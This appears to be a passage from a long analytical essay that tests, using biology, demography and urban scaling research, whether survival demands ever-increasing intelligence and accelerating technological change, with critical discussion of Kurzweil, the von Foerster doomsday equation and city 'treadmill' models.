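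Larger brains may matter more where animals can't easily move away. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* finds that island birds have larger brains than their mainland relatives. The birds that settled the islands did not come from especially large-brained lineages, so most of the difference evolved after they arrived. One plausible reason is that a bird on a remote island can't easily fly elsewhere when food runs short.

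### What big brains do for birds and mammals

Larger animals usually have larger brains, so most studies use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict. This is an imperfect measure of intelligence. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) cites an experiment on birds and mammals in which absolute brain size predicted self-control, but relative brain size had no strong link with it.

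In 2005 the ecologist Daniel Sol and his colleagues analysed more than 600 cases in which people had released birds in new places, and found that species with relatively large brains were more likely to establish themselves. *Smart Moves* reports the same for amphibians and reptiles in six of seven world regions. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food there is too scarce to support an organ that uses so much energy. For parrots in the United States, *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no sign that brain size mattered (p = 0.341, so chance alone would produce a link at least that strong about a third of the time). The only factor that clearly mattered was how long ago the species first arrived.

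Sol, Székely and colleagues, in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (2007), compared yearly death rates in 303 wild populations of 224 bird species and found that adults of species with relatively large brains died less often. Among birds of similar body weight, 6–12% of cockatoos die each year, compared with about 35% of willow ptarmigan and 50% of spruce grouse, which have much smaller brains (Harvard Gazette, *Big brains better for birds*, 2007). An adult with a steady 10% yearly risk of death can expect to live about ten more years, compared with about two at 50%.

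That is a large difference for the individual, but it doesn't show that cockatoos are the safer lineage. If half the adult grouse die every year, the population holds steady as long as each pair raises one chick a year to adulthood. If 10% of adult cockatoos die every year, each pair needs to raise only one chick to adulthood every five years. Both populations can last indefinitely, and the grouse may recover faster after a disaster.

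#### Extinct mammals and endangered ones

Extinctions are a more direct test of survival. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared the skulls of 291 living mammal species with those of 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when humans were spreading and the climate was changing quickly.

Survivors' brains were 83% larger than those of extinct mammals of the same body size when a single trend line was fitted to all the species. But whole groups with small brains, such as the giant ground sloths and the giant relatives of armadillos, had died out, and they may have shared other weaknesses. Allowing for differences between the main orders of mammals reduced the gap to 53%, and allowing for the full family tree reduced it to 14%, which is probably the fairest guide to what brains contributed. Body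 size mattered more than brain size, but a model with both predicted extinction better than one with body size alone.

Dembitzer and colleagues also found that brain size had evolved at similar rates in the extinct and surviving lineages. The survivors' brain size had apparently evolved before the crisis, for other reasons, and happened to be useful during it. This fits the claim that intelligence can help a lineage survive, but doesn't support the idea that the danger made intelligence grow.

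Gonzalez-Voyer, Gonzalez-Suarez and colleagues found a different pattern in 474 species of living mammals, about a tenth of all mammal species according to Inside Science (*Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, 2016). They used path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from its effects through other traits. Species with larger brains had longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, which made them more vulnerable to extinction. Brain size had no direct effect across the whole sample, but in primates it was also directly linked with greater vulnerability.

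The biologist Eric Abelson found that living mammals with relatively large brains were more likely to be endangered, according to Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. He later studied carnivores over the past 40 million years. In UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*, he says that a doubling of brain size went with considerably lower odds of extinction for most of them, but made little difference for the largest tenth. He thinks humans have "completely changed the landscape of extinction".

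This is plausible, since slow breeders struggle to replace heavy losses from hunting or habitat destruction. It can't be the whole explanation, because humans probably also helped to kill off the large mammals in Dembitzer's sample, where the bigger-brained species did better. The studies also measure different outcomes, endangerment and extinction, and an endangered species may still survive.

#### What a big brain costs a primate

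Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, quantify this trade-off in primates using standard deviations, which measure the typical spread between species. A primate species with a relative brain size one standard deviation above average has its first offspring 0.6 standard deviations later and gives birth 0.5 standard deviations less often. Its maximum lifespan is only 0.2 standard deviations longer. In the species with the largest brains, a population would hardly grow even if none of its members died.

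The longer lifespan doesn't seem to make up for all this, so Song and van Schaik looked for another benefit. In 18 wild primate species, they found that one extra unit of relative brain size went with a 0.77-unit improvement in the survival of young females to breeding age. They attribute this to bigger-brained parents protecting and feeding their young better. They acknowledge that the cause might instead be that slow-breeding mothers, whatever their brain size, take fewer risks while their young depend on them.

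If their explanation is right, primate brains make up for their drawbacks mainly by keeping a few offspring alive. That is risky, because a population that can barely grow in ideal conditions can't withstand many extra deaths. Adaptable birds may have a similar problem. SciTechDaily's *Big brains, big problem* describes work by Rodrigues and Botero (2025) that linked larger brains in birds to greater risk from climate change.

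### When the surroundings are other minds

Rivals can become harder to cope with as an animal gets better at coping with them, whereas winter does not. If each side's intelligence is part of the other's surroundings, each improvement on one side increases the intelligence the other needs, and this might continue without any change in the physical world.

Early humans may have put this kind of pressure on other predators. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020), in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*, examined fossils from the last four million years and found that large carnivores died out faster as the brains of human ancestors and their relatives grew. The extinctions also coincided with changes in vegetation, so their timing alone can't show what caused them.

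The biologist Leigh Van Valen made the best-known argument that survivors must keep improving. In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), he plotted how long the members of many fossil groups had lasted and concluded that within a group, the risk of extinction does not fall with age. If half the genera in a group die out every 10 million years, a genus that has already lasted 50 million years has the same 50% chance of dying out in the next 10 million as one that has just appeared.

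Van Valen explained the constant risk of extinction by arguing that each species' surroundings keep getting worse because its competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". Palaeontologists have since found exceptions to the constant risk, including young groups that were more vulnerable than old ones.

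Even a perfectly constant risk would not prove a race, because droughts and volcanic eruptions that struck at random would produce the same pattern if species had no way to improve their chances. A race, if there is one, also need not involve intelligence, since snails can evolve thicker shells in response to crabs' stronger claws.

#### Machiavellian intelligence

Evolutionary races in intelligence are most likely within a species, where rivals have similar abilities. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, proposed by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and developed by Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, primates evolved large brains to outwit one another over food and mates. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* notes that species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, deceive one another more often. It also objects that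 if living in a close group mainly means being exploited, it's hard to see why any primate would stay in one.

Biologists still disagree about whether social life or food did more to drive the evolution of large brains. Gavrilets's *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015) calls the support for ecological explanations of human brain evolution relatively weak. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reaches the opposite conclusion for octopuses, squid and their relatives, and cites a study in which a fruit diet predicted primate brain size better than group size did. Fruit eaters have to remember where and when trees are in fruit, but they also get more energy to run a large brain, so the link with diet doesn't show that large brains evolved for finding food.

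In models, an arms race in intelligence can at least start by itself. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved small artificial neural networks that had to decide whether to cooperate with each other. Among these networks, intelligent strategies created selection for more intelligence.

Gavrilets and Vose modelled such a race in *The Dynamics of "Machiavellian" Intelligence* (2006). Males in their model compete for mates with tricks that they invent or learn from others, and genes control how many tricks a brain can hold and how well it learns. At first, hardly any males can learn, so each trick is lost when its inventor dies. Once they learn well enough for tricks to spread, there are more tricks for a bigger brain to pick up, and brain size and the number of tricks increase together in a runaway burst. Then the disadvantages of a large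 brain stop the growth. The model produces substantial intelligence within 10,000 to 20,000 generations, which for humans is a few hundred thousand years. According to *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, any skill, Machiavellian or not, will do if it is hard to master, has to be copied accurately and helps its owner to reproduce.

#### Why races stop

A simple example shows why the food needed to run a brain makes intelligence level off. Suppose an animal gains 10 units of food for each level it is above its rival in intelligence and loses 10 for each level it is below, and a brain at level x needs x² units to run. Going from level 4 to level 5 takes 25 − 16 = 9 more units, so it is worthwhile. Going from 5 to 6 takes 11 more, so it isn't. Both rivals stop at level 5, where each uses 25 units and neither is ahead. If a richer diet halved the food needed at each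 level, both would stop at level 10 and use 50 units each, which would leave them worse off than before.

A race escalates as long as the benefits of the next step outweigh its burdens. For animals, those burdens include the need for food, difficult births and long childhoods, and they tend to grow with each step. Rival machines would face different burdens, so their race might stop at a different point. PsyPost's *Humans are the exception* reports that the largest mammals have smaller brains than the usual trend would predict, and that birds show a similar ceiling. The researchers suspect a general limit but don't yet know whether such burdens explain it.

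Some evolutionary races cycle instead of escalating. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards come in three types. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates well against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated ones to mate. When one type becomes common, the type that beats it spreads, so the three take turns being common and the competition continues without requiring any of the lizards to become more intelligent.

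In an escalating race within a species, an individual that falls behind may leave no descendants. Premise 3 then holds for its family line until the race levels off. But the species as a whole may need no more intelligence than it did at the start. It can even become more fragile, because large brains come with slow reproduction and its members need them only to compete with one another.

### Whether human brains have shrunk

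Human brains tripled in size over about 2.5 million years, but some researchers think they have shrunk since the last ice age. Tattersall's *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) gives a mean of 1,499 millilitres for 29 skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age in Europe, and describes a significant reduction afterwards. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the loss over the past 10,000 years at about 10%, or 100–150 millilitres. Bodies also got smaller, but *Shrunken Social Brains?* cites evidence that brains shrank more than that would explain.

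The 29 skulls range from 1,285 to 1,775 millilitres. With that spread, chance would typically shift the average by only about 20 millilitres, too little to account for the reported loss. A bigger worry is that the surviving skulls may not be typical of the people alive at the time in sex, body size or region.

Researchers also dispute when the decline happened. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues placed it at about 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed their data the following year and found no such decline. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) describes a model in which brain size decreases by only about 20 grams, starting around 180,000 years ago, long before farming or cities.

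DeSilva's team suggested that people could manage with smaller brains because they had begun to share knowledge and decisions, as ants do. *Shrunken Social Brains?* offers some support from simulations, in which pairs of small-brained agents that evolved to interact showed neural activity about as complex as that of larger-brained agents that evolved alone. Gavrilets and Vose had also expected cognitive abilities to decline in modern societies if large brains no longer helped people have more children.

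If groups did take over part of the work, each person may have needed less intelligence while their society needed more. A smaller brain isn't necessarily a less intelligent one, though, and poorer diets among early farmers could also have made brains smaller. The case for shared knowledge doesn't depend on brain size, since a potter in a farming town can rely on what the neighbours know.

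## What exponential technological change is, and what it predicts

Large brains take hundreds of thousands of years to evolve, but a new technology can change people's surroundings within a decade. Premise 4 contains two separate claims, that technological change is exponential and that it speeds the growth of complexity. Computers could double in power every two years, for instance, without doubling the number of different situations that anyone has to deal with.

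### Three ways to grow

One rule covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a).

Here x is the quantity that grows, dx/dt is how much it grows per year, and k scales that growth. The percentage growth rate is k·x^a, so a determines how strongly that rate depends on x.

If a is 0, the growth rate is always k. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. At 2% a year, x doubles about every 35 years for as long as the rule holds. No date is special, because the curve looks flat on the left of a chart and steep on the right whether the chart ends in 1800 or today.

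If a is above 0, the growth rate rises as x grows. Dividing both sides by x^(1+a) and integrating gives

x^(−a) = x₀^(−a) − a·k·t.

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·k·x₀^a), when x becomes infinite. If x starts at 1 and k is 2% a year, this takes 50 years when a is 1, 500 years when a is 0.1 and 5,000 years when a is 0.01. So in this model, even a very slight link between size and growth rate produces a finite-time singularity.

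Logistic growth comes from adding a ceiling, K, to the exponential rule:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K).

The bracket is close to 1 while x is small and falls to zero as x approaches K. The yearly increase is largest when x is half of K.

In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The hyperbolic one has a = 1, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 10.

| Years | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
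|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 100 | 5.06 | 7.39 | none |
| 200 | 9.04 | 54.60 | none |

After ten years, the highest value is less than 3% above the lowest, and historical data are rarely that accurate. By year 40 the hyperbolic curve is clearly above the other two, but those still differ by less than 5%, and a higher ceiling would keep them close for longer. A good fit to early data is therefore weak evidence of which curve a technology is on.

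### Kurzweil's law

The inventor Ray Kurzweil set out his law of accelerating returns in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress keeps getting faster. He expected the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. He also thought that the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, which makes growth faster than exponential but still finite at every date. His date of 2045 for the singularity is therefore an estimate of when machines will far surpass human intelligence, not a date when growth becomes infinite.

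Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noted that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since 1958 (Sharov and Gordon 2013, *Life Before Earth*). The doubling time later lengthened to about two years, but even at that rate the number grows by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. Kurzweil extended the trend back to 1900 by plotting how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy. Mechanical calculators, relays, valves, transistors and chips each improved along an S-curve, and each time a successor took over before progress stopped.

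Not every technology keeps improving exponentially. Adams found that ocean steamers doubled in power every decade, but today's airliners cross the Atlantic no faster than those of the 1960s.

Kurzweil charted milestones across history as a whole. Some of his charts draw on a list that the forecaster Theodore Modis compiled from thirteen sources and reproduced in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). The list has 28 entries, from the Big Bang to the internet, and the gaps between them shrink from billions of years to decades.

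The spacing of this list makes it hard to dismiss the usual objection that people pick milestones in hindsight. Between 10 billion and 100 years before 2000, every tenfold span of time contains two to four milestones. Three fall between 10 billion and 1 billion years ago (the origin of life, cells with nuclei and multicellular life). Another three fall between 1,000 and 100 years ago (the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution, and a cluster that includes modern physics, radio and the car).

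Any list spaced like this produces a hyperbola, with a singularity close to the date the compiler counts back from. People know recent history in much more detail than ancient history, so they might well produce such a list even if important events had always come at a steady rate. Someone who made one in 1500 would probably have found a singularity near 1500.

History may still have sped up. Population is a fairer test, because nobody has to decide which people are important enough to count.

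### The doomsday equation

The 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began with an idea about cooperation. In most species, crowding makes life harder, so growth slows as numbers rise. Humans can communicate, however, so they can act almost as a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger population may make a stronger player. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with population. Fitting this rule to their population estimates, which ran from the time of Christ to 1958, gave them

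N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the rule above, this makes a almost exactly 1. The estimates typically missed the curve by about 7%.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

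For more than thirty years, the formula's main fault was that it was too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

The growth rate fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s, some twenty years before total population fell below the curve. The formula requires a rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5% in 1960 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.3% by 2000. The total kept matching the formula for those two decades even though the supposed cause of the growth had stopped working. Anyone who judges a technological trend only by its running total could miss the same kind of change.

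TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) traces the change to falling birth rates. Fertility was below replacement level in developed countries by the 1980s and falling quickly in the developing world. Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

*Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a letter that a woman in Nova Scotia sent von Foerster in November 1960. She wrote that overpopulation would soon come under control if women could have only the children they wanted. Her forecast proved more accurate than von Foerster's equation. Population growth slowed while there was still food and land to spare, mostly because couples chose, for their own reasons, to have fewer children. This is a problem for premise 5, which says that nothing caps the process, because people's preferences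 can cap growth just as shortages can.

#### What the error margin left out

The paper's margin of five and a half years covers only the scatter of the data around the curve. It leaves out the main doubt, which was whether the curve was the right one. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), demographers objected at the time that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The doubling time on the curve is half the time left until the predicted date, so the formula has given a doubling time of less than nine months since the spring of 2025.

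Later fits show that the data only loosely determine the date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reports that two researchers fitted data up to 2000 using dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable fit with a doomsday around 2100. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted a simple hyperbola to data from 1000 to 2020 and got 2084, with a stated margin of 0.6 years. New data and a different method moved the date by nearly sixty years, about a hundred times that margin.

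Yakovenko also found that a single hyperbola doesn't describe all of history. Population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, tripling every three thousand years or so, and then somewhat faster. The steep hyperbola began only around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Instead of a singularity, he predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. This already looks too low, although his data series runs slightly lower than the UN's. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts population at around 8.3 billion, and it is still growing.

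#### Whether it was a forecast

As the date approached, the economist Javier Birchenall wrote in *Science* that the equation's failure was "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances" (quoted by Slashdot). Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha had discussed the original paper with von Foerster, and says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to project a fixed rule onto a system that can adapt, and to persuade people to act.

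The paper partly supports Rocha. Its last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by reducing families to just over two children. But it also expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations. MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and still couldn't say for certain what he intended. Birchenall's warning holds either way, because many people have since made similar extrapolations in earnest.

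### Inventions as combinations

Technology might accelerate because people make new things by combining old ones. Bellina and colleagues model this with Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible, the set of things one step away from what already exists.

Suppose that at each step, every combination of existing elements, including each element alone, produces a new element. M elements have 2^M − 1 combinations, so one element becomes 2, then 5, then 36, then about 69 billion. In the version for milestones, only a fraction of combinations succeed, and longer ones succeed less often, but growth is still explosive.

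Bellina and colleagues then replace the separate steps with continuous time. If M is now the number of milestones so far, this gives

dM/dt = ν·e^(βM),

where ν sets the time scale and β depends on how often combinations succeed. Write ρ for dM/dt, the number of milestones per year. Differentiating gives dρ/dt = βρ², which is the growth rule with a = 1. The rate of milestones therefore follows a hyperbola to infinity.

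Earlier researchers had fitted hyperbolas to Modis's list and to a similar one by Alexander Panov, and found singularities in 2029 and 2027. Bellina and colleagues' fits gave 2058, give or take 18 years, and 2016, give or take 3. They point out that 2016 has already passed and that such dates depend heavily on where the data end.

Bellina and colleagues also show that the infinity comes from the switch to continuous time. In the example above, the continuous version starts at 1 and reaches infinity after exactly one step, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2. The step-by-step version never becomes infinite, because each step adds a finite number. Real inventions also come one at a time, so they warn against reading much into the singularity.

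They are right about the mathematics, but the step-by-step version still reaches 69 billion three steps later. If invention worked like this, the lack of a true singularity would make little practical difference. Real inventors are slower because trying out combinations takes time, money and people. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that their model includes no such limits and so can't predict a slowdown.

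Patents have grown more slowly than the milestone model would suggest. The US patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it uses. Since about 1900 the number of patents has grown exponentially, with no sign of a singularity, while the number of different codes grew roughly linearly until 1980. By 2020 there were 160,586 codes, and on the fitted curve only about one in 821 new patents added another, so most inventors were recombining familiar kinds of technology.

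This weakens the second half of premise 4. A survivor has to match only the situations that need different responses, and the number of those situations may grow more like the number of codes than the number of patents. The codes are a rough guide at best, since officials decide when a technology deserves a new one. A single new kind of technology, such as nuclear weapons, can also matter more to survival than thousands of others.

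### Single technologies and the whole

Sharov and Gordon similarly distinguish the fastest technologies from civilisation as a whole. Chips, hard discs and DNA sequencing have at times doubled in performance in about a year. Sharov and Gordon estimate what they call functional complexity, roughly the range of useful things a civilisation can do, from the number of scientific papers, which doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and the number of patents, which doubles about every 25 years. They conclude that functional complexity doubles every 15 to 25 years, about twenty times more slowly than the leading technologies.

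In twenty years, a technology that doubles every year improves about a millionfold, while the whole only doubles. If the intelligence needed to survive grows with the logarithm of complexity, one possibility considered earlier, it rises by the same amount every twenty years. A society could plausibly keep up through schooling and better institutions.

Sharov and Gordon attribute the gap to bottlenecks. Investors fund whichever industry is holding growth back, and that industry advances very quickly until something else becomes the bottleneck. In 2013 they thought computing was no longer the bottleneck, and expected its progress to be less revolutionary than in the previous thirty years. Progress in AI has since proved them wrong about computing. Their general point still seems right, because a faster chip doesn't by itself speed up a clinical trial or the building of a power station.

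Sharov and Gordon's estimate has two weaknesses. Counts of papers and patents measure output, and the patent codes suggest that the variety of technology grows more slowly. They also expect the doubling time to stay at about twenty years because it was stable for billions of years while genomes grew. But by their own figures, it was 376 million years for genomes and about 3 million for the brains of human ancestors. It has shortened greatly whenever a new way to store and process information appeared, and they give no strong reason why that couldn't happen again.

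### Who counts the milestones

Modis uses the same list as Kurzweil but draws the opposite conclusion. He assumes all the milestones are equally important and measures the complexity each one added as 1 divided by the number of years until the next. He then fits an exponential curve and a logistic curve to these values, using each milestone's position in the list instead of its date.

On the logistic curve, complexity is now at its peak, and future milestones will come further and further apart, in 2033, 2078, 2146 and so on. On the exponential curve, there should have been new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Modis says none of the five appeared.

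Even if he is right about that, the result isn't evidence against a technology that simply doubles every two years, or against Kurzweil's date of 2045. His curve is exponential in the number of milestones, which makes it hyperbolic in calendar time, with a singularity in about 2021. Each gap between milestones is slightly less than half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total. After the fifth missing milestone, infinitely many more should have followed within about eight months.

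The case for the logistic curve also depends heavily on the most recent data point, because Modis finds that the two curves fit about equally well everywhere else. That point is the 45-year gap between a cluster around 1950, which includes nuclear energy and the transistor, and another around 1995, which includes the internet. The exponential curve predicts a gap of only about 29 years. If Modis had ended the gap with the personal computer, around 1980, the exponential curve would have fitted. He also cites the coffee simulation as evidence that complexity eventually falls, although its result turned out to be wrong.

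Bellina and colleagues used the step-by-step version of their model to forecast the next two milestones for 2045 and 2065, though they call the second forecast purely speculative. They seem to have misdated Modis's list. Modis counts years back from 2000, but they count the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the internet in 2015 and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1970. With his dates, their forecasts become 2025 and 2045, and their singularity moves from 2058 to 2038.

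AI progress in 2025 and 2026 is an obvious candidate for the next milestone. AI systems now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and more than a billion people use them. The timing fits the corrected forecast of 2025 and is only a few years earlier than Modis's forecast of 2033. Modis suggested that advances in AI, robotics and several other fields might together make up that milestone. The two models' dates for the following milestone are much further apart, with 2045 in one and 2078 in the other.

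Even then, the answer will depend on who compiles the list. One of Modis's thirteen sources, the chemist Paul Boyer, expected the next two milestones to be environmental devastation and the disappearance of humans. A supporter of the exponential curve could fill Modis's five empty places with the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, AI that predicts protein shapes, and mRNA vaccines. Modis would presumably reply that none of these ranks with nuclear energy or the internet. Neither side set a rule for ranking milestones in advance.

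The argument about survival needs a narrower rule than any of these writers use. An event should count only if it brings a danger or a need that existing responses don't cover. Nuclear weapons would count, but the first flowering plants probably wouldn't, at least for most of the animals alive at the time. A list made by this rule would be much shorter, and the gaps between events might not shrink.

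## Whether growth needs ever faster problem-solving to avoid collapse

Counts of milestones and patents are, at most, evidence that technology has been changing faster, not that anyone has to keep up. But one theory of how cities grow implies that cities do have to keep up, because the larger a city becomes, the sooner it needs its next major innovation, and it collapses if the innovation comes too late. This is the strongest quantitative version of the argument because it includes an equation for how fast the demands rise.

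### The treadmill in a growing city

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities within the United States, China and Europe. They found that many quantities depend on a city's population, N, in the same general way:

Y = Y₀N^β.

Y is the total for the whole city, Y₀ is a constant, and the exponent β depends on the kind of quantity. Homes and jobs have an exponent of about 1, so a city with twice the people has about twice as many. Things that people produce by interacting have higher exponents, such as 1.12 for US wages, 1.15 for the economic output of Chinese cities and 1.27 for US patents. Serious crime also has a higher exponent, 1.16. Infrastructure has a lower exponent, such as 0.83 for the road surface of German cities. At these values, a city with twice the people has about 11% more economic output per person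 and 11% less road surface per person.

To see what this does to growth, suppose that a city spends all its output in two ways. Upkeep takes R per person per year, and each additional person takes E. Then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N.

If β is below 1, output per person falls as the city grows, until it only covers upkeep and growth stops. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, each newcomer makes everyone else more productive, so growth keeps speeding up and the population reaches infinity at a finite date, much as in the doomsday equation.

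No city gets that far, because it runs short of resources first. Output per person then falls below upkeep and the city starts to shrink. A smaller city produces less per person, so it shrinks further. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that only a major innovation can prevent this, by changing the values in the equation and starting a new cycle of growth. The new cycle starts with a larger population, however, and the time until its singularity is roughly proportional to

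1/N^(β−1).

With an exponent of 1.15, a city ten times larger has about 71% as much time (1/10^0.15). The table shows the time available, as a share of what a city of one million has, for this exponent, the exponent for patents, and New York's exponent, which Bettencourt and colleagues put at 1.09.

| Population | β = 1.09 | β = 1.15 | β = 1.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 81% | 71% | 54% |
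| 100 million | 66% | 50% | 29% |
| 1 billion | 54% | 35% | 15% |
| 8.3 billion (everyone alive) | 44% | 26% | 9% |

Bettencourt and colleagues call this need for ever faster innovation an "accelerating treadmill", but it accelerates slowly. With a scaling exponent of 1.15, a hundredfold increase in a city's population halves the time it has to innovate before collapse. For that time to fall to a tenth, a city of one million would have to grow to 4.6 trillion people.

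The length of the first cycle is much less certain. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate about 50 years for a city of a million, assuming that a person takes about 20 years to become productive. That figure fits an exponent of 1.1, but the same formula gives 17 years with an exponent of 1.15.

Their direct evidence for the cycles is the history of New York, whose population grew in shorter and shorter accelerating bursts, with brief slowdowns between them. They also cite world population and Kurzweil's charts of technological change. But population growth had fallen behind the hyperbolic curve decades before they wrote, and the charts depend on who chose the milestones.

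### Disputes over the exponent

The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts that people in larger US cities tend to produce more. But in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), he found that a power law based on population predicted a city's output no better than many other formulas, and worse than some. Once he accounted for how much each city specialised in high-level services, size had no significant effect.

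*The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) reports that Bettencourt and his colleagues replied in 2013 that the other formulas fit well but not better, so they are merely viable alternatives. That may be enough to defend scaling as a description of cities, but not to establish the singularity. Suppose output per person rises by the same amount every time population doubles. Over the range of real city sizes, this is hard to distinguish from output per person rising as a small power of population. But in the growth equation, it makes population grow faster than exponentially while staying finite at every date.

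The result also depends on where researchers draw a city's boundaries. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) reports that most urban indicators scale in proportion to population wherever the boundaries were set. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that changing the boundary can move a quantity into a different scaling class, for example by shifting its exponent from above 1 to below it. Even a reliable exponent above 1 wouldn't prove that size makes cities more productive, because productive cities also attract people.

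A more basic problem is that the growth equation describes one city over time, while the exponents come from comparing many cities in the same year. In *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) found that the exponent for wages across 363 US metropolitan areas stayed close to 1.13 from 1969 to 2015, but averaged between 4 and 5 when they followed each city separately. Much of the difference probably arises because wages rose everywhere, whatever happened to population. If a city's population grows by 1% a year while its total wages grow by 4.5%, its exponent is about 4.5, even though the extra people didn't cause most of the extra pay.

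*On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities* (Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2019) offers some evidence on the other side. The researchers followed 5,507 Brazilian municipalities over time and found that the scaling exponents varied from place to place. After they removed outside influences and kept only the places that were growing fast enough, the average came close to the exponent found by comparing different cities at a single time. Some growing cities could therefore still need ever faster problem-solving, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the pace required.

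The burdens of size, such as rent and commuting, may also stop a city's growth well before any singularity. The equation holds upkeep per person constant, whereas *Superlinear cities, finite limits* (Sarkar, 2026) gives these burdens their own exponent. If it is higher than the exponent for benefits, burdens eventually cancel out the benefits. For example, if benefits have an exponent of 1.1 and burdens 1.2, and the net benefit per person peaks at 100,000 people, then the total net benefit peaks at about 43 million and falls to zero at about 102 million. A city that could grow only from its net benefit would level off at 102 million without facing a singularity, although its benefits per person, before subtracting burdens, would still be rising.

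In Sarkar's data on 102 Australian urban areas, average rents and commuting distances rise faster with city size than average pay does. Sarkar notes that this isn't a full account of costs and benefits, because the rent tenants pay is income for landlords.

### One global city

The treadmill describes cities, so applying it to a whole civilisation requires a further step. Michael Wong, who later led the team behind the law of increasing functional information, and Stuart Bartlett proposed one in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022). They conjecture that the internet is turning the world into a single city, because people no longer have to live close together to exchange ideas. If so, the whole civilisation would face the same shrinking deadlines, and sooner or later a deadline would be shorter than the time it takes to innovate. They call the resulting collapse asymptotic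 burnout.

They say that in theory, a civilisation with an exponent below 2 could meet every deadline forever, because the lengths of the cycles add up to infinity. That holds if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle instead multiplies the population by ten and the exponent is 1.15, each cycle lasts 71% as long as the one before, and all the cycles together last only about 3.4 times as long as the first. If the first cycle lasts 50 years, infinitely many innovations would have to arrive within about 170 years.

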